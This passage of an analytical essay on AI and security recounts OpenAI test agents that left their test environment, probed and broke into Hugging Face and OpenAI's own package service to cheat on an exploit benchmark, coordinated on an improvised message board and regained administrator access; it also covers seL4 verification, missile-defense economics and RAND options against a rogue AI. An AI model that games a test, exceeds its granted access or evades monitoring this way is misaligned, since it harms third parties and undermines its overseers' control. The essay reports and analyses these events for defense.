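The oddities often share an innocent cause, such as a faulty update, so real systems raise more false alarms than this. An intruder can also spread its actions over many machines. Hugging Face had to connect thousands of faint signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes, and the successful actions were hidden among the failed ones. The failed attempts gave the defenders more chances to notice the intruder, consistent with the argument for the defender, but also made it harder to see what the intruder had achieved.

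The defenders then used AI to find out what the agents had touched. It helped them analyze the recorded actions, rebuild the sequence of events and list the exposed credentials. It also helped them separate real damage from decoy activity and decode most of the files the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It revoked the affected credentials, closed the weaknesses in the pipeline and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. When OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

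The response was fast for an investigation but too slow to stop the agents from getting administrator's access, which they had within the first 13 hours of an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend delayed the response, although the company does not say so.

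### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had much more time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to its servers | Nobody detected the probing at the time |
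| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator's control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
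| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on July 20 |

The first entry became public only in September. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the traces, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who examined the traces thought the agents had been testing Hugging Face's network for ways in, but saw no evidence that the agents got in. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this activity in May could have prevented the July intrusion. That is plausible but hard to establish, because OpenAI found a serious break-in on July 5 and its repairs did not prevent the next one.

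In early July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses its responders had found and removed a credential that many agents shared. From July 8, agents used other weaknesses in the package service. KataGo's developer had a similar problem with the ring attack, although in OpenAI's case only a few days passed between the repair and the new method.

The people who saw the warnings also lacked the full picture. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize, in early July, that agents were coordinating through a message board. Information can therefore fail to pass between teams as well as between programs. One team may see a strange message and another a network scan, and each may reasonably treat its own observation as a local fault.

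OpenAI's commercial products have a safeguard that the test lacked. A second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI later ran this reviewer, a bounded service, on records of the attack, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it reviewed. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Both results are preliminary. The records came from agents that had never faced the reviewer, so they show little about how well it would catch agents that have learned to avoid it.

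Outright prevention would have needed several controls that do not fail together, as OpenAI's report now recommends.

### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Its staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house meant that no provider could block the work and that the stolen credentials in the logs weren't sent to another company.

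An intruder who wants help with a malicious program and a responder who wants to know what that program did may submit the same text. A filter that reads only the text must then allow both or block both, however accurately it detects malicious programs. To treat them differently, it needs information about who is asking and what they are authorized to do.

Vetted access programs like Project Glasswing address this, but approval can take weeks, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for less than three days. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the incident, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. That costs money that many smaller organizations would rather spend elsewhere. A model good enough to decode an attack may also help someone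 prepare one.

The safeguards restricted only the defenders. OpenAI had disabled them for the attacking agents in order to test the models, and a criminal could get a similar result with an open-weight model or a jailbreak. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. The filters may still stop many less capable attackers. But a defense plan that depends on hosted AI services has to account for the possibility that they will refuse to help during an attack.

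### What if the agents had wanted to stay?

The agents were not trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while mapping what it could do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, which believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI also thinks the agents were looking for solutions. METR has a slightly different interpretation, that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked rather than steal the answers. In all these accounts, the agents had no use for Hugging Face's systems beyond the test.

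The agents' tasks were narrow and had an end, but nothing effectively limited how the agents could pursue them. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and some may be impossible. The 198 made up 22 percent of the exercises but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part in the board. An exercise with no available solution gave a persistent agent, like the chess system in Minsky's remark, a reason to keep widening its search.

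An agent seeking lasting control would probably have behaved differently. It could have made fewer attempts, waited between them and avoided storing stolen material in public places. It would also have had a reason to alter software that other companies download. The OpenAI agents did change one private code repository and propose the change for inclusion, but it never reached a released product. Hugging Face's success against conspicuous agents with no apparent interest in keeping their access is weak evidence that it could have caught a stealthier one.

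Waiting also has disadvantages for an attacker. An agent that waits for months has to survive routine updates, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines. It must also communicate occasionally, which gives defenders more activity to correlate. The damage at Hugging Face was recoverable because the company could replace what the agents had stolen or changed. The test solutions are an exception, since nobody can make them secret again, but their loss did little harm.

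Removing an intruder completely was harder at OpenAI. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access, without needing a hidden program that had kept running. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. An intruder that planned to return could leave key material on purpose, in places that responders were less likely to search.

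OpenAI could also stop the agents by shutting down the models they ran on. By July 23 it had stopped all workloads using that family of models and locked away the model files, apart from one version that it found and shut down on July 29. If an agent had copied itself to stolen servers, no owner could have switched it off, and the defenders would have had to find every copy.

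## A proved-correct operating system and the attacks its proof left out

The agents got into Hugging Face because a few of their many attempts worked. Formal verification aims to produce software that an attacker can't break, however many attempts they make. Engineers state what the software must do, describe the machine it runs on, and prove mathematically that the software always does what they stated. The best-known example is seL4, the operating system that Drexler cites. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two processor attacks that could leak secrets without contradicting anything the developers had proved.

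### A proof about a four-digit PIN

Suppose a door lock stores a four-digit PIN. Its program compares a guess with the PIN one digit at a time, rejects the guess at the first digit that differs, and opens the door if all four match. The property to prove is that the lock opens if and only if the guess equals the PIN. In the model of the machine, the lock compares digits correctly and nothing changes the PIN during the comparison.

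The proof has two cases. If the guess equals the PIN, no comparison fails, so the door opens. If it doesn't, the program rejects the guess at the first digit where the two differ. Testing every combination of guess and PIN would take 100 million runs, while the proof covers them all and would be no longer for a forty-digit PIN.

One gap would be enough for an attacker, but within this model there is none. More computing power or a cleverer search won't help the attacker, because a true theorem has no counterexample to find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a proof completes the defender's search at once, even if the defender doesn't know how many flaws there were to begin with.

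Compilers provide some practical evidence for this. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could not find errors that produce wrong code.

The lock still has a weakness. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is right, because it goes on to compare the second. A thief with a precise timer can try all ten first digits, keep the slowest, then move on to the next digit. This takes at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. The lock still opens if and only if the guess equals the PIN, but the model didn't include response time. A designer who thought of this could make the lock compare all four digits every time, then also prove that the response time doesn't depend on the PIN.

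### What the seL4 developers proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can defeat every protection that depends on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only a few jobs, such as passing messages between programs and controlling which memory each may use, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the machine code that a processor runs.

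They first wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request. They then used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can take it over by sending it malformed requests. The model lets the programs running on the kernel do anything, so the theorem also covers malicious programs that nobody has thought of yet.

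The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

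The 2009 paper also lists what the proof takes for granted.

| Assumption | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | The machine code could contain a flaw that the C code doesn't |
| The assembly code is correct | The kernel could mix up two programs' data when it switches between them |
| The 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel could start in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
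| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | A program could read outdated data |
| The hardware is correct | The processor could ignore a restriction that the kernel has set |

The developers have since shortened this list. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a properly configured seL4 stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission.

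Klein and colleagues concede that a proof like theirs can't catch a mistake in the specification. They argue that people are more likely to notice such a mistake because the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts.

A proof also makes software harder to update. Adding one simple request to the kernel took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. A set of larger features took several months to design and write, and another one and a half to two years of labor to verify. A defender who has to respond to a new attack within days could not wait that long.

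### A helicopter under attack

Between 2013 and 2017, DARPA tested whether a verified kernel could protect a real machine. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, a red team of professional hackers first attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team.

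The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which runs the camera and communicates with the ground. The mission software originally ran as a single application on the Linux operating system, so an intruder in any part of it could reach everything else. Boeing's engineers put seL4 underneath and split the application into isolated parts. They rewrote the parts that handle communication and encryption in a safer programming language, but left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities. The only route seL4 gave the camera software toward the flight computer was through messages to the mission manager, which checked them.

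According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team then spent six weeks attacking the new version without success. DARPA next gave the team full control of the camera software's copy of Linux. The team also had all the code and documentation, but it could not break out of the camera's part of the system. It failed again in February 2017, while the helicopter was flying with a pilot on board.

This defense held against adaptive attackers who had full knowledge of it, unlike the 12 fixed defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. It may have held partly because it enforced an exact rule about where the camera software could send messages. The code filter that leaked no secrets also enforced an exact rule.

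DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck, which is a stronger claim than the seL4 team makes. The team had proofs about the kernel and parts of the software that connects components, but not about the security of the whole helicopter. The network software was ordinary C code. For the program's research quadcopter, the team also assumed that the encryption was unbreakable and did not consider radio jamming. The red team's failure after six weeks is good evidence that the isolation worked, but a hostile state could spend years on an attack.

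### Secrets in the timing

A processor is much faster than its main memory, so it keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Programs that take turns on a processor usually share its caches. A spy program can fill a cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time how long it takes to read its data again. A slow read means the other program displaced that piece of data from the cache. The slow reads reveal which parts of memory the other program used, even though the spy program never reads those parts.

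Spectre made this much more dangerous. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed the cache. An attacker can induce wrong guesses that make harmless code in another program read a secret and use it to choose which memory location to access. If the secret is one byte, there are 256 possible locations, and the attacker can tell from timing which one the processor used, then repeat the process for the next byte. Meltdown left a similar trace. On affected processors, a program could briefly compute with data from the kernel's protected memory before the processor blocked the read.

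seL4's theorems remained true. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification "has no concept of time", so it makes no claim about leaks through timing.

The developers knew about this omission. Computer scientists had been writing about leaks through unintended channels since 1973. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) recall in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that the seL4 team had at first considered it infeasible to prove that there were no such channels. Spectre was surprising because the attacker did not need to plant a malicious program next to the secret. Innocent code could leak it, so a limitation that had looked minor left ordinary computers open to attack.

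### Adding time to the specification

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) argues that operating systems should isolate programs in time as well as in memory, and presents a version of seL4 that does. The kernel divides the large caches so that programs that must not share information use separate parts. The smaller caches and the prediction mechanisms inside each processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches programs. Because the reset may take longer when there is more to clear, the kernel also waits until a fixed time to start the next program.

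Ge's version could not close every leak. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction for resetting some of their internal state. No change to an operating system could fix that, so researchers in Zurich and Sydney added the missing instruction to an open-source processor, which increased its circuit area by only 0.4 percent.

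Buckley and colleagues tested the result on this processor. In one test, a program tried to signal to a second program, the spy, through the traces that the kernel's code leaves in a cache. When both programs used the same copy of the kernel, the spy received about a hundredth of a bit per measurement. When each had its own copy, the leak was too small to distinguish from noise.

A measurement can miss a leak that nobody thought to test for, so the team also wants a proof. The 2023 paper proves that a kernel is free of these leaks if its security proofs track every memory address it might touch and the hardware meets certain requirements. The result covers only a single processor core and programs that never communicate with one another.

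More than eight years after Spectre, seL4 has a defense that has been tested on one experimental processor, but the team still has to prove that the kernel meets the condition. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that the team's original method changed the kernel's specification in more than 125 places, and many existing proofs relied on those parts staying the same. After many repairs, more than 685 broken proof steps remained, so the team switched to another method. As of September 2026, it was still working on the proof for the abstract specification and on the extension to the C code.

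Most useful systems also need their programs to communicate, which creates further leaks. Suppose one program may send data to a second but must learn nothing in return. If they share memory, the second program changes the cache when it reads the data, and the first can detect this by timing its own access. A prototype avoids this by having the kernel copy the data from one private area to another.

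### Finding what the specification left out

Trying to write a proof can reveal a missing assumption. Ge's version of seL4 loaded certain shared data into the cache before every switch so that the cache would always be in the same state. When Buckley and colleagues tried to describe this step formally, they found that it didn't guarantee the same state, because the result depends on the processor's rules for which data to discard. Manufacturers generally don't publish those rules.

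A published list of assumptions also helps people decide where to look for flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a 2026 release of the kernel followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. The release included security fixes, and the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues but doesn't say how Anthropic found them. Attackers can read the same list, because seL4 and its proofs are public.

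People who studied how processors behave discovered Spectre, which neither route had uncovered. More than one group found it independently, and anyone can buy a processor and measure its timing, so a well-funded attacker could plausibly have found it too. Chip makers have the advantage of owning the design files, but an attacker who found Spectre first could have used it quietly, because a program that only reads its own memory and measures time does little that a security log would record.

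A bounded service could do much of this searching, such as auditing the start-up code or measuring whether one program's timing on a particular chip depends on another program's secret. Each task has a clear end, but someone must first write down the assumption it checks.

A proof checker helps people find unwritten assumptions only within the model. If a step fails without a certain fact, the team has to state that fact to complete the proof. No step would have failed for lack of a fact about clocks, because nothing in the seL4 theorems mentioned time. Similarly, Klein and colleagues argued only informally that the kernel's view of its own memory is consistent, because their model did not require them to prove it.

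The broader question is what one program can learn about another by any means. Developers could give this question to an AI service with a week of computing time and no authority to change anything. The service would still be bounded, but it would need to know about chip design, electronics and many other fields. It could report new assumptions, but it could never report that it had found them all.

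### AI-written proofs

Until recently, few projects could afford formal verification. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on the seL4 kernel, puts that kernel's cost at about $350 per line of code. It also cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times the work, or about 1,100 person-years, while ten separate modules the size of seL4 would take about 110 in total. This favors dividing a defense into small services, provided that something keeps them isolated and their interfaces are simple.

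The interfaces need proofs too. Sison's July 2026 paper points out that nobody has finished proving that seL4 behaves as its manual leads programmers to expect. For example, a program can call the kernel to wait for a signal from another program. A proof about the waiting program has to assume that the kernel eventually returns the signal without changing anything else the program relies on. The existing theorems don't provide this guarantee in a usable form, although the proofs for some cases are almost complete.

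CompCert's proofs took six person-years and are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). AI systems have begun to take over this work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs for Iris, a logical framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. Without human help, the agent proved all 4,257 statements in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about standard components of the programming language Rust.

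The people who built Iris had already worked out which statements to prove. Their proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, in which language models failed to prove a theorem from seL4 even after several rounds of corrections based on the checker's error messages. The two results involve different models and different proofs, so they don't show how close AI is to verifying a new kernel.

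Unlike an AI-written patch, which can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, an AI-written proof is correct if it passes a sound checker. People have to review only the statement it proves, but they have to review that carefully. If the specification for the door lock said that it opens *only* when the guess equals the PIN, a lock that never opened would satisfy it.

The abstract specification for seL4 took about four person-months, while the seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years. If AI wrote the whole proof, it would remove most of the labor, and developers could verify updates much faster. But automating the proof would not correct a mistake in the specification, which defines what the kernel should do, and it would not have prevented Spectre.

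### Systems that nobody designed

Much of what defenders want to protect has no specification, and perhaps can't have one. Even the engineers who designed the processor and wrote the kernel left a whole class of attacks out of their description of the system. A hospital's staff is harder to specify, because nobody designed it and nobody can list everything that might persuade a nurse to open a door.

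That objection is strong against a claim such as "nobody can hijack this helicopter", because hijacking could also involve the radio, the ground crew or the people who load the maintenance software. It is weaker against narrower claims. A bank can't prove that its employees will never fall for a fraud, but it could prove that its payment software never sends more than $10,000 without approval from two registered devices. An attacker then has to deceive two people or steal two devices, and either attempt might alert someone. The proof limits what a deceived employee can do, much as CaMeL limits what a language model can do after a prompt injection.

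Some physical limits are also easy to state, such as a cap on how much weapons-grade uranium a group may hold. Software could enforce the cap on every recorded transfer, and engineers could prove that it does. But whether the records match the warehouse's contents depends on scales, seals and inspectors, which attackers will target if they can't break the software. A government that dismissed inspectors to pay for the proof could end up less secure than before.

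## Missile and drone defense: the cost of each interception

A proof covers every attack within its model, so the defender needs no more resources to stop the millionth attempt than the first. In missile defense, each incoming missile requires separate interceptors, so an attacker who can't find a gap in the defense may still exhaust its supply of interceptors. Since the late 1950s, American planners have been calculating when that would happen.

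### Nitze's criterion

The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one more attack divided by the cost of launching it. If another missile costs $30 million and the interceptors to stop it cost $15 million, the ratio is 0.5. A lower ratio is better for the defender. When the ratio is above 1, the attacker can offset any addition to the defense for less than the defender spent on it.

In the 1960s, US analysts put the ratio of defensive to offensive cost at about 20 for Nike-X, a planned defense against Soviet missiles. The ratio was high partly because the Soviet Union could aim a new missile at any city, while a short-range interceptor protected only the area around its base. The United States would have had to add interceptors at many bases to offset one missile. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, compared an earlier system, Nike Zeus, with fallout shelters. He said Nike Zeus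 would cost $700 for each life saved, while shelters would cost $40.

The question came up again with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense research program that President Reagan proposed in 1983. In a speech on February 20, 1985, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze set three conditions for deploying such a defense. It had to work, survive an attack on itself and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that any addition to the defense had to cost less than the addition to the attack that it offset. Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010) describes the conditions as also a political device that officials who wanted arms control agreements could use to hold back ambitious defenses that were unlikely to meet them.

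The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a directive Reagan issued in May, made survival and marginal cost official tests for missile defenses. It calls the cost test "much more than an economic argument" because the ratio affects what the other side does next. If the ratio was below 1, the Soviet Union would have little reason to respond with more missiles, but above 1, a new defense could provoke a larger attack force. Soviet officials were already threatening such a buildup, and a week after Nitze's speech a US diplomat noted their argument that SDI would force them into it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

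Supporters of SDI disputed the numbers. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that new technology had changed the old cost ratios and that Soviet countermeasures would cost more than critics thought. It described as extreme a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the defense. Neither side had a working system to measure, so both relied on forecasts.

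Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, had a more basic objection. He worried that opponents could use the criterion to block any first deployment, because a new system has large fixed costs, according to *SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 memo by White House staff members Tobey and Steiner. Suppose a system's radars and satellites cost $50 billion. They would add $500 million to the cost of stopping each of the first 100 missiles, even if stopping the 101st took only $15 million in interceptors. Tobey and Steiner thought he had a point but wanted to keep the criterion, and the administration compromised by removing specific cost comparisons from its guidance. Conversely, a defense can pass a marginal-cost test and still be too expensive to start.

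The criterion matters less when the attacker can't easily build more weapons. According to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*, the existing US system is meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. A rich country might accept a poor cost ratio against such an attacker. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, says the planned successor, Golden Dome, is meant to defend against all adversaries, including those with forces comparable to America's. Adversaries that strong could respond by building more missiles, as Nitze feared.

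### Layers and decoys

Interceptors sometimes miss, so planners give the defense several shots at each missile. Suppose 100 missiles arrive and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, one shot at each missile leaves 20, a second shot at the survivors leaves 4, and a third leaves 0.8. There is still about a 55 percent chance that at least one missile gets through, and one nuclear warhead can destroy a city.

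Firing all three shots at once takes 300 interceptors. A defender who can see the result of each shot before firing the next needs only about 124, because the second round has 20 targets and the third has 4. Waiting for each result takes time, which a defender can gain by placing layers along the missile's path. A 1980s paper on missile defense for Israel, held by the Reagan Library (2025), argues that several layers of limited effectiveness can add up to a very effective defense.

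Decoys can make this defense much less effective. In space, a light balloon travels alongside a real warhead because no air slows it down. If each of the 100 missiles releases one warhead and nine decoys that the sensors can't tell apart, the defender faces 1,000 objects. If it fires 300 interceptors at 300 different objects, it destroys about 24 warheads and about 76 get through. Firing three interceptors at every object would take 3,000.

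Decoys also raise the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's. In the first example, three interceptors at $5 million each stopped a $30 million missile. Suppose the attacker adds nine decoys that cost $1 million in total, and the defender fires three interceptors at each of the ten objects. The attacker then pays $31 million and the defender $150 million, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 4.8 even though the interceptors work as well as before. Better sensors would help. The defender could also wait until the atmosphere slows the lighter decoys, but each interceptor could then protect only a small area.

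The main US system against long-range missiles tries to hit warheads in space. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) assessed it for the American Physical Society. According to the summary in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the study found the system vulnerable to countermeasures and hard to expand at a reasonable cost. The study group did not expect it to be reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. Grego is affiliated with the Union, a longtime critic of missile defense, but the group also included members from two US nuclear weapons laboratories.

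### A floor that more layers can't lower

The calculation that left 0.8 missiles assumed that the layers fail independently. Now suppose that 2 percent of the time a single fault, such as a corrupted warning signal, blinds all of them. With n layers, the average number of missiles that get through is:

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 100 × 0.2ⁿ

| Layers | Missiles through, independent failures only | Missiles through, with the shared fault |
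|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.03 |

The number of layers appears only in the second term, so adding layers cannot bring the average below 2. With three layers in place, adding a fourth lowers the average from 2.8 to 2.2, while halving the chance of the shared fault instead lowers it to 1.8. The average combines many attacks in which almost no missiles get through with the one in fifty in which all 100 do. An adaptive attacker will try to cause the shared fault deliberately, and if it succeeds, it no longer depends on the 2 percent chance that the fault occurs on its own.

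Designers can remove some shared faults. In the system the Congressional Budget Office modeled for Golden Dome, each layer could keep working if an attack cut its link to national command, according to The Washington Times (2026). But if the layers all depend on the same warning satellites, losing those satellites could disable them together.

The attacker can also shoot at the defense. The 1987 plan for SDI relied on about 220 satellites. When the White House asked how they would survive, the Pentagon answered in half a page, which Tobey and Steiner found disappointing. The answer covered the Soviet Union's existing interceptors but not ballistic missiles reprogrammed to hit targets in orbit, which Tobey and Steiner warned could open a hole in the defense.

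### What Golden Dome might cost

President Trump first said that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities he had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years.

According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, 7,800 interceptors in orbit would account for more than 60 percent of Golden Dome's total cost, yet they could engage only 10 targets at once. They would circle the Earth constantly in low orbit, so at any moment most would be too far from a given launch site to help. The thin air at that height would also drag them down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they could burn up within about five years, in which case the United States would have to launch about 1,560 replacements a year even if nobody attacked.

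Sixty percent of the total is about $715 billion, or more than $70 billion for each missile that the orbital layer could engage at once. If the cost grew in proportion, an attacker who added an eleventh missile to the salvo would force the defender to add 780 satellites. The ratio would be below 1 only if that missile cost more than $70 billion. The $70 billion is an average, and later satellites might be cheaper, but if a missile costs $200 million, they would have to be about 350 times cheaper to pass Nitze's test. Spreading out the launches would give the satellites more chances to intercept, but the attacker has no reason to do so.

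The CBO had to guess the design behind its estimate because the government has published few details. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert quoted by the Inquirer, stresses how many assumptions the CBO made about the interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says outside estimates just multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Another analyst, Todd Harrison, projects a cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the orbital interceptors, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports. Guetlein has told Congress that cost may keep the orbital interceptors out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

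The CBO judges that even the $1.2 trillion system would not fully stop a large attack by Russia or China. It also calls the system's strategic effect unclear, since that would depend on how an adversary perceived the defense and responded to it.

### Who can pay for longer

The cost of one exchange doesn't determine who wins a long contest. Drones are a good example, because an army may face them every night for years. In Ukraine and the Middle East, defenders have fired expensive missiles at much cheaper attack drones, and Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones to reduce the cost.

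In an invented example, an attacker launches 100 drones a day at $50,000 each, and the defender destroys every one with a $1 million missile that never misses. The defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker, the same ratio as for Nike-X. Over a year, the attacker spends about $1.8 billion and the defender $36.5 billion. A defender who can spare $40 billion a year can continue indefinitely. One who can spare only $20 billion a year, with another $33 billion in reserve, can hold out for two years.

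But the defender may run out of missiles before it runs out of money. If it has 5,400 in stock and its factories make 10 a day, firing 100 a day empties the stock in 60 days. A larger budget helps only if someone can build more missiles in time.

Now the defender adds interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and hit half the time. It sends several at each attacker and saves its missiles for the attackers that get past them.

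| Interceptor drones per attacker | Missiles used per day | Defender's cost per day | Cost-exchange ratio | Missile stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100 million | 20 | 60 days |
| 2 | 25 | $26 million | 5.2 | 360 days |
| 3 | 12.5 | $14 million | 2.8 | About 6 years |
| 4 | 6.25 | $8.25 million | 1.65 | Indefinitely |

In the last row, the defender still pays more than the attacker per exchange but can keep going because its factories replace missiles faster than it fires them. If the attacker doubled its launches to 200 a day, the stock would start to shrink again but would last about six years. The defense is vulnerable because the interceptor drone has a narrow specification. If the attacker switched to drones too fast for it to catch, the defender would be back in the first row, with twice as many targets, until it had a faster interceptor.

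An expensive interception can still be worth the money. A $1 million missile that stops a $50,000 drone from destroying a $100 million power station saves the defender $99 million. The ratio of missile cost to drone cost helps show how long the defender can keep firing, while the value of what the drone threatens determines whether a particular shot is worth taking.

### When the attacker is a rogue AI

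The defenders Drexler imagines would start with far more money and computing power than a hostile agent. They could afford an unfavorable cost ratio for some time, provided their weapons did more damage to the agent than to themselves. Vermeer (2025) examined that condition for RAND, an American research organization, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered what the United States could do, quickly and alone, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government.

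| Option | Cost to the defenders | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics | Damaged power grids, communications and computers, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and the agent may have backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the military | The internet has too many alternative routes |
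| "Digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | Lost computing power, and programs that may be hard to remove later | The agent may adapt faster than they do |
| A hunter/killer AI that finds and deletes the agent | A possible second system out of control | The limits that keep it under control may make it too weak |

The first option would take about 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, based on Vermeer's estimate that each one produces a strong enough electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, which might protect the computers inside while the power grid failed. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless they had been convincingly warned beforehand.

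Shutting down the internet may be easier to start than to finish. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Closing these servers would stop most name lookups within about a day, but a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and private networks would still carry traffic. A successful shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would have to hunt for its remaining copies without the internet.

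Vermeer thinks the last two options are relatively more promising, though highly speculative. He calls them "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no agency, which sounds close to a bounded service. But a program that breaks into other people's computers, copies itself and rewrites its own code has few limits on its means, even if its task is narrow. Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI strong enough to win may not be reliably under human control. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centers while the adversarial agent had to steal capacity from scattered machines. If capability depends mostly on computing power, this advantage could make up for the limits placed on the hunter/killer AI.

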